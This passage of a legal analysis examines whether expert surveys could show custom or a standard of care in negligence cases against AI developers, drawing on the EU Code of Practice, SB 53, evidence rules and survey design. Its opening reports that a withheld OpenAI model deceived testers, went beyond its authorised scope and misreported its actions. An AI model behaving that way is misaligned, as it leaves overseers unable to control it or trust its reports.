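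Six weeks later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

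This precedent is useful to a claimant because it shows that a large developer can withhold a finished model because of its test results, even with a launch planned for the following month. If another company released a model after similar results, its lawyers would struggle to argue that no commercial developer could be expected to hold one back.

But the cancelled launch is weaker evidence about pausing, because withholding one model didn't require OpenAI to stop developing the next. And OpenAI withheld it because it behaved badly in tests, whereas the survey statement was about dangerously capable models. The decision on training in August matches the survey better, even though the cancelled launch is easier to explain to a jury.

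#### The promise Anthropic dropped

By contrast, The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that the organisers of the November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision appears to conflict with the average of 1.6 in favour of pausing, one of the stronger results for a survey statement that would cost companies money.

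The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the 2023 survey statement doesn't mention competitors. A respondent could believe that all developers should pause when a dangerous capability appears, but that little would be gained if one paused alone. Anthropic's decision was specifically about unilateral pauses, and the survey didn't measure support for those.

Withdrawing a promise is also different from breaking it. To show that Anthropic acted carelessly, a claimant would need to identify a model whose capabilities would have led a careful company to stop developing it. The old promise might still help the claimant, because a company that once promised to pause can't easily say it had never thought of pausing.

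Pausing would be hard to call a custom when one company paused some of its training and another gave up its promise to pause alone. A claimant could borrow Hand's reasoning and argue that OpenAI was right and the others were too lax. The defendant's best answer would be that pausing is a heavier burden than buying a cheap radio for a tug, because a developer that stops training may lose months to its rivals.

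OpenAI seems to think that the industry lacks common rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes what the company calls a starting point for shared safety standards. An executive's signature on such a proposal is also a form of endorsement, and a court would have to check it against the company's conduct in the same way.

### What "best practice" means in the European Code

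A company that is legally required to do something can't defend itself by showing that its competitors don't do it. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk with large effects on society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply.

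The Code defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Neither definition requires independent experts to accept a practice.

A survey of specialists would be awkward evidence of best practice in this sense. The providers are companies, and 11 of the 2023 respondents who gave their names worked for one of them, Google DeepMind. Under the Code's definition, those 11 people's answers would at most help to show what a single provider accepts, and the answers of academics and policy specialists wouldn't count. Those answers might count as evidence of the state of the art, since some of these specialists do research at the forefront, but a majority vote is a strange way to identify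 it because the newest safety method may have only a dozen supporters.

Like Hand, the drafters did not let the industry set its own standard. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company could therefore fall short even if it follows practices that all its competitors accept.

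For three of the four practices, signatories have a definite duty, and even those duties leave a good deal to judgment.

| Practice | What signatories commit to | What a survey could still help with |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Test for each systemic risk before putting the model on the market, with at least state-of-the-art methods | Which methods specialists considered state of the art on the release date |
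| Outside evaluators | Use qualified independent evaluators as well as internal ones, with two exceptions | How many evaluators, and what experience and access they need |
| Staged release | None specifically, since gradual access is one example on a list of possible safeguards | Whether a careful company would have chosen it for this model |
| Pausing | Continue development, release or use only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable | Whether the company's own criteria for acceptable risk were defensible |

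The Code allows two exceptions to outside evaluation, one for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe, and one for a company that searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The commitment on pausing is weaker than it appears, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Participants in the thresholds survey strongly opposed letting companies set such limits alone.

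The Code also gives 20 business days, or about a month, as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The chatbot developer's staff spent about that long on red teaming, so the developer could cite the figure to defend its timetable. The user would reply that the Code calls for outside evaluators as well. Neither point helps much, because one man's overdose is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

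#### How much weight would a court give it?

Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The Code has no direct force in an American or English negligence case, but it could still influence one. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. The European Commission's list of signatories gives this some support, since xAI, for example, signed only the safety and security chapter.

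However, a lawyer shouldn't present the Code and the surveys as independent of each other. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 survey and took part in the thresholds survey, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter.

The Code may prove more valuable for the records it creates. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by another of the vice-chairs, reproduces a commitment to record why a company relied on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art measure. Signatories must also report to the EU's AI Office on how they tested a model and what access they gave outside evaluators. Confidentiality rules protect much of this material, so a claimant would probably need a court order to see it. But unlike an opinion survey, it would show what companies did and why.

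### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mostly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

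A company could comply by saying that no outsiders were involved. The law doesn't require it to hire outsiders, release the model in stages or pause. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published frameworks and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

American courts often treat the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself, but usually only when the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The injury to the man who took the wrong dose falls far short of that, and a company with 200 employees may be too small for the law's main duties to apply. His lawyers would still have to argue that the company failed to take reasonable care.

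For large developers, though, the disclosures could gradually replace surveys as evidence of custom. After a few years, a lawyer could read every company's published reports and count the releases in which outside evaluators took part. Expert opinion would then serve a narrower purpose, such as helping a court decide whether two weeks of outside testing with restricted access was worth much.

Expert opinion would also matter when a company had obeyed every rule. Complying with a safety law is generally good evidence of care but, like following a custom, not a complete defence, because the legislature may have set only a minimum. If specialists overwhelmingly said that careful companies go further than SB 53 requires, a claimant could use their answers much as the barge owners used the one line that had bought radios. The comparison would be stronger if at least one company had gone further.

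## What would make a survey admissible and persuasive?

American judges generally let a jury hear about a survey if a qualified witness can show that the researchers asked the right people suitable questions. English judges also consider whether the survey is worth its cost. Schuett and colleagues had no lawsuit in mind when they ran their 2023 survey, and they registered their plan in advance, which gives it two advantages over many surveys made for a trial. Its main weaknesses in court would be that the researchers didn't ask about competence and that outsiders can't check how the answers varied with the respondents' jobs.

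### The American rules

A survey answer is hearsay when it is offered in court, because it is a statement made outside court that the party offering it wants the jury to believe. American courts normally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. Sixty years ago, courts had not settled whether to accept surveys at all, according to *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025). The guide is a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center publish for judges, now in its fourth edition.

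Federal Rule of Evidence 703 largely removed the objection. Like Iowa's rule, it lets experts rely on inadmissible material that others in their field would reasonably use. The federal rule's drafters had opinion polls in mind, and in their note, reproduced in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, they tell judges to consider whether the polling techniques were valid.

But an expert who is allowed to rely on a survey is not always allowed to describe it to the jury. Under *Rule 703*, the side that called the expert can disclose otherwise inadmissible data only if their value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. The former safety researcher in the chatbot case could therefore base his opinion partly on the 98% figure and still be barred from mentioning it.

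The safety researcher may also be the wrong person to present the survey. Diamond and colleagues expect anyone who testifies about other people's survey to know its target population, sampling, questionnaire, missing data and statistics. In a case about the music service Napster, a judge held that an expert could not credibly vouch for surveys that he had barely overseen. The injured user would do better with two witnesses. A survey specialist could defend the method, and the safety researcher could explain the answers and testify that people in his field rely on such surveys. The farmer in the Iowa dental case lost his verdict partly because no one had testified to that last point.

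Under Rule 702, the judge is a gatekeeper for all expert evidence, scientific or not, according to the official note in govinfo's *Rule 702* (2023). Since 1 December 2023, the party calling an expert has had to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The rule's text, as set out by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, requires the testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

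Daniel Capra, reporter to the committee that drafted the change, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that the amendment rejects earlier decisions treating unreliability as a matter of weight. Those decisions let judges admit unreliable evidence and leave the jury to discount it. In a note quoted in HCBA Lawyer's *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* (2023), the committee called such rulings "an incorrect application" of the rules. A lawyer offering the 2023 survey therefore can't assume the judge will leave every complaint about its hand-picked respondents to cross-examination. Diamond and colleagues still think a flaw can affect either admissibility or weight, depending on how serious it is.

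Expert evidence also has to fit the dispute. Berger's *Evidentiary Framework* repeats the Supreme Court's example of an expert on the phases of the moon, who can help a jury decide whether a night was dark but not whether a full moon made someone behave irrationally. The 98% figure fits the question of whether specialists knew of outside red teaming and recommended it, but fits poorly if the question is whether a month of in-house testing was competent.

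Surveys of experts have helped persuade courts. In *People v. Williams* (2006), a New York judge let an expert testify about research on eyewitness mistakes, partly because a published survey showed that specialists generally accepted the findings. The researchers had asked respondents how much they published and compared the most productive with the rest, so the judge could see that many were leaders in the field. Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, asked respondents for no background information except their gender and sector.

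### How the 2023 survey measures up

Judges first ask whether the researchers surveyed the relevant population. Diamond and colleagues describe a dispute over software that police use for digital evidence. The survey should have covered potential buyers, but it covered people who used photographs in police work and had no influence on buying the software. A developer could raise the same objection to a survey of policy specialists who have never tested a model.

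Surveying too many kinds of people is a less serious flaw than leaving some out, because an analyst can pick out the relevant answers. Here an analyst could look at the averages for lab staff, but not at the answers of people who had run a red team, because nobody asked respondents whether they had.

Hand-picking respondents doesn't by itself rule a survey out either. Most consumer surveys in American trade mark cases use non-random samples. Judges have more reason for caution when a party wants a precise percentage for a whole population. In a 2022 wage case, a Kentucky judge rejected purposive sampling because deliberately chosen workers might not represent the others. A Texas judge admitted a convenience sample in 2006 and explained to the jury how it differed from a random one. The injured user should accept a similar instruction and claim only that many recognised specialists endorsed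 outside red teaming.

The agree-or-disagree format counts against the survey. Diamond and colleagues report that this format has inflated agreement by about 10% in several studies, though a reduction of that size would still leave a large majority in agreement. In the survey's favor, respondents could answer "I don't know" to any statement, which discourages guessing.

The survey was more neutral than one that New York's prison department used in *Marria v. Broaddus* (2002). The department's questionnaire to prison administrators opened with "We need your help" and explained that their answers would help to defend the department in court. The judge excluded it. Schuett and colleagues did nothing like this, but they told people that they were working towards best practices. Three days before the survey closed, they reminded the people at their workshop to take part. Some respondents may therefore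 have answered soon after discussing with the researchers how to put safety practices in place.

### Open data, hidden respondents

The survey closed in May 2023, nearly three years before the release in the chatbot case, so nobody can accuse the researchers of helping either side. They also registered their questions and planned analysis, published their code and most of their data, and listed where they departed from the plan.

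Registration is valuable because American rules don't oblige a party to present an unfavorable survey, so a plaintiff could commission three surveys and show the jury only the most favorable one. Not all surveys that reach the courts come with this much detail. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), a majority of the US Supreme Court relied on a summary of a consumer survey, and four dissenting justices complained that the summary included no questionnaires and few details of the sample.

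Schuett and colleagues withheld the demographic data and written comments to keep anyone from identifying respondents. They also collected names and opinions in separate questionnaires. If they kept no link between the two, they could not reveal who gave which answer, even under a court order.

Keeping respondents anonymous weakens a survey less than it may seem. Survey respondents rarely testify, and a promise of confidentiality encourages them to be frank. Judges have refused requests for respondents' names, and Diamond and colleagues think the other side should run its own survey instead of questioning the same people again.

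The missing sector data are a bigger problem. A party that has a survey's raw data should generally give them to its opponent, whose expert can then repeat the analysis. Here neither party would have the full data, so the developer's expert couldn't find out why the paper gives two different numbers of academics, or whether the lab staff's enthusiasm came from a few individuals.

Diamond and colleagues suggest a compromise for surveys of small workplaces, in which the opposing expert sees the sensitive data but the client does not, since the client may be the respondents' employer. That would suit AI surveys, but the 2023 team could reasonably refuse because it told respondents it would protect their identities. The public data are probably good enough to show that many specialists recommended external red teams by May 2023, but they are much weaker evidence of opinion inside the companies.

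### The English rules

English civil courts no longer exclude evidence just because it is hearsay. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the court allows only what it reasonably needs to resolve the case. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. Where expert opinion varies, the expert's report must summarise the range and give reasons for the expert's own view. The professor who considers in-house testing sufficient would therefore have to acknowledge that many specialists recommend testing by outsiders, and the 2023 survey would be an obvious source.

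A survey made for the trial would meet more resistance. Interflora, a flower-delivery network, sued Marks and Spencer for using "Interflora" as a search keyword for online advertisements. In the dispute recorded in ICLR's *Interflora Inc v Marks and Spencer plc* (2012), the Court of Appeal refused to let Interflora call witnesses it had found through a survey. According to Edwin Coe's *Interflora v M&S*, Interflora had started with unreliable data and planned to select the witnesses most favourable to itself.

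The judges accepted that witnesses might usefully expand on the results of a statistically reliable survey. This would give the chatbot developer some support if it wanted to call one or two respondents who approved of its testing, but the survey itself would have to be sound.

The court also set out a procedure, summarised in Shepherd and Wedderburn's *M&S v Interflora*. A party may run a pilot without permission, at its own risk as to costs, but needs permission for anything further. When the case returned in 2013, the court required that the evidence be likely to have "real value" and that this value justify the cost, the Law Gazette reported. The same court then refused a survey in a dispute between Zee Entertainment and the company zeebox (Burke and Smith, 2014, *Passing off*).

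These decisions may matter less for AI. Judges can draw on their own experience as shoppers when deciding whether shoppers would confuse two brands, but few have experience of red-teaming a chatbot. According to a 2014 ruling discussed in *Survey evidence* (2014), English judges have been more receptive to surveys on whether the public has come to recognise a mark as belonging to one company. Both that question and the *Bolam* question of whether a body of practitioners accepts a practice concern what a group of people think.

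### The date of the opinion

In 1947 two patients at an English hospital were paralysed by a spinal anaesthetic. Disinfectant had probably seeped into the glass containers through invisible cracks, and competent anaesthetists did not then know of this danger. The Court of Appeal cleared the hospital in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), and Lord Justice Denning said that judges must not look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". Anaesthetists surveyed in 1954 would have condemned the way the hospital stored the drug, but their answers would have been useless as evidence of what was careful in 1947.

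The same rule applies to AI, where practices change faster. If the chatbot came out in March 2026, the 2023 survey was 34 months old by then. Respondents answered before any company had published a policy on severe risks. OpenAI had only announced that it planned to commission third-party audits, and Schuett and colleagues could find no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Many respondents were therefore endorsing the idea of audits. By 2026, people in the field had seen some outside assessments and could have become more supportive of them or more doubtful.

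An old survey can still help show that a precaution was known. But a court needs opinions from close to the release date to determine what competent people accepted, and a year's difference may be too much.

A survey conducted for the trial has the opposite problem. If the case reached court in 2028, respondents would have to remember what they thought two years earlier, before they had heard about chatbots giving out dangerous doses. Telling them to judge by what was known in March 2026 would help, but they can't simply forget what they have learned since.

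A better solution is to repeat the same survey every six months, whether or not anyone is suing. Suppose 30% of specialists in January 2026 considered it unacceptable to release a chatbot without outside testing, and 50% did in July. If opinion changed steadily, the figure in March was about 37%. If each survey has a margin of error of five points, the change between them has a margin of about seven, so a 20-point shift would be too large to explain by chance.

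### Designing a better survey

The researchers should first define the population by role. For the chatbot case, it could be everyone who has designed, run or reviewed safety tests of a general-purpose model in the past two years. That includes engineers who have never published anything, but not well-known commentators without testing experience. The researchers could survey policy specialists separately.

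#### Building the list

The overlap between two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many of these people there are. Suppose one team collects 300 names from published test reports and another collects 250 from conference programmes and professional contacts, with 125 names on both lists. Half of the second list is also on the first, which suggests that the first list covers about half the field, so the field would contain about 600 people.

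The two lists together contain 425 different names, so about 175 people would still be missing. Prominent people tend to appear on every list, which makes this estimate too low. The researchers should keep looking, ask companies and testing firms to add names, and publish the rule that decides who qualifies. They should also explain who is probably still missing and how those people might have answered.

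#### Drawing the sample

The researchers would then divide the list by employer and draw names at random within each group. This prevents one large company from dominating the sample by chance, and it lets an analyst check whether the result changes when the defendant's own staff are left out.

#### Asking the questions

Respondents should first say what their own teams do, before anything in the survey suggests what a careful team would do. They should then read a dated description of the case that states the cost and delay of outside testing but leaves out the accident. After reading it, they should say whether they would recommend outside testers and whether going without them would be acceptable. The researchers should vary the order of these two questions, because someone who has just recommended outside testers may be reluctant to call their absence acceptable.

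| Subject | Possible wording | What the answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Own practice | "Before your team's last release, how many days did people from outside the company spend attacking the model?" | Custom |
| Recommendation | "How many days of outside testing, if any, should this company have paid for?" | Endorsement, including how much testing people have in mind |
| Acceptability | "Was it unacceptable to release this chatbot without outside testing?" | Whether competent people accept the omission |

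Each question needs an "I don't know" option, and the last needs space for reasons. Diamond and colleagues recommend testing a questionnaire first, usually on 25 to 75 people like the intended respondents. That would use up between 4% and 12.5% of a field of only 600 people, so the researchers might start by testing it on specialists who left such jobs shortly before the two-year limit.

A control group would make the results more informative. A randomly chosen half of the respondents could read the same description, except that the company did hire outside testers. Suppose 45% of those who read the original version call the testing incompetent, compared with 15% of those who read the altered one. The 15% presumably dislike something else about the company's work, so the lack of outside testers accounts for about 30 percentage points. However, each version would get only half the answers.

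### How many answers would it take?

Researchers surveying a very large population need about 384 answers (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05²) for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. The 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence, and the two 0.5s represent an even split of opinion, which requires the largest sample.

A small field needs fewer responses, because each one covers a larger share of the field. A field of 600 people needs 384 ÷ (1 + 383 ÷ 600), or about 234. If opinion were split 90 to 10, the margin of error with 234 responses would shrink to about three points.

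The table divides those answers among four employer groups in proportion to their size. The group sizes are invented.

| Employer group | People in the field | Answers needed | Margin for that group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developers | 300 | 117 | 7 points |
| Smaller developers | 120 | 47 | 11 points |
| Outside testing firms | 100 | 39 | 12 points |
| Universities and nonprofits | 80 | 31 | 14 points |
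| Everyone | 600 | 234 | 5 points |

The chatbot company has 200 employees, so a court may care most about smaller developers. To get a margin of error of five percentage points for that group, the researchers would need answers from about 92 of its 120 members. They could survey extra people from smaller developers and give each of those answers less weight in the overall total.

If seven people shared a minority view, a random sample of 234 would also have only about a 3% chance of missing all of them.

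The calculation assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't. To get 234 answers, the researchers would have to invite about 260 people at the 90% response rate of the Iowa malpractice survey, about 422 at the 55% rate of the 2023 survey, and about 534 at the 44% rate of the thresholds survey. At the 25% rate of the 2024 effectiveness study, they would have to invite about 933, more than the 600 people in the field. It would be better to invite 300 people and spend the budget on payments and reminders than to invite all 600 and do little to encourage them to answer.

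### What stands in the way

#### Secrecy and fear

The question about people's own teams is the hardest to ask. Many employees have signed confidentiality agreements, and an honest answer could become evidence against their employer. American law gives researchers no privilege over what respondents tell them, so they can't guarantee that a court won't order them to hand over their records. It is safest not to collect names with the answers. Even then, employer, seniority and specialism together might identify someone on a team of ten.

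Researchers can protect respondents further by adding chance to the answers. Before answering a question such as "Did your team release its last model without outside testing?", each respondent secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one or a two answers yes regardless of the truth, and everyone else answers honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes was an honest answer or required by the roll.

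The researchers can still work out the overall percentage. If 60% answer yes, about 33 of those points come from die rolls that required a yes. The other 27 come from the two thirds who answered honestly, so the true figure is about 40%. This protection raises the margin of error from about five points to about nine. It also may not satisfy a strict confidentiality agreement, so the researchers should ask companies for permission to question their staff. A refusal would leave a gap in the sample, and the report should say which companies refused.

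#### Cost

Graber and colleagues quoted a rate of $300 an hour for medical experts in 2005. At that rate, paying 234 AI specialists for half an hour each would cost $35,100. Building the list of specialists, writing the description of the defendant's test programme and hiring someone to present the results would add to that. An English judge might well find the total too high for one man's overdose claim. A neutral body could repeat a survey every six months for use in many cases, but the survey would have to describe typical test programmes rather than one defendant's.

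Repeating the survey creates another problem in such a small field. If 234 of 600 people answer each time, about 91 of the respondents to each repeat will also have answered the previous survey. Having taken the survey before can change how people answer, so the researchers should compare newcomers with repeat respondents.

### Panels and joint surveys

A Delphi panel, like the one Saeri and colleagues ran in 2025, would supply participants' reasons for their ratings, which a survey lacks and a judge applying *Bolitho* would find useful. But participants may move their ratings towards the group's average because they are tired of disagreeing, and a responsible minority's view could disappear by the final round. A court should therefore get the ratings from every round. First-round ratings show how many participants held each view independently, and later ratings show which views survived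 criticism. Even so, a panel of volunteers can't show what share of the field agrees.

The two sides could also commission a survey together, since agreeing in advance leaves less to argue about at trial. In *Wilhoite v. Olin Corp.*, an Alabama case with about 10,000 plaintiffs, the parties jointly wrote a questionnaire to replace much of the usual evidence-gathering, and neutral interviewers administered it. In *Scott v. City of New York* (2008), the parties negotiated the design with a magistrate judge's help, and an independent firm ran the survey. In the chatbot case, the two lawyers would first have to agree on the wording of the description.

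Such agreements are rare, partly because a party that commissions its own survey can quietly drop it if the results are bad. If the other side has seen the questions, dropping the survey looks like an admission that the results were bad. A judge can still encourage cooperation by commenting on a draft. In *McNeilab v. American Home Products*, Judge William Conner invited the parties to submit their survey plans, and the plaintiff changed its design on his advice. English judges have more control, because they can refuse permission for separate surveys and order the parties to share a single expert.

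In American trade mark cases, judges have sometimes inferred that a plaintiff who could afford a survey but didn't commission one expected bad results. Courts have not established this inference in negligence claims against AI developers, but if a wealthy developer attacks the 2023 survey's sample, the user's lawyer will probably ask why it never paid for a better survey.
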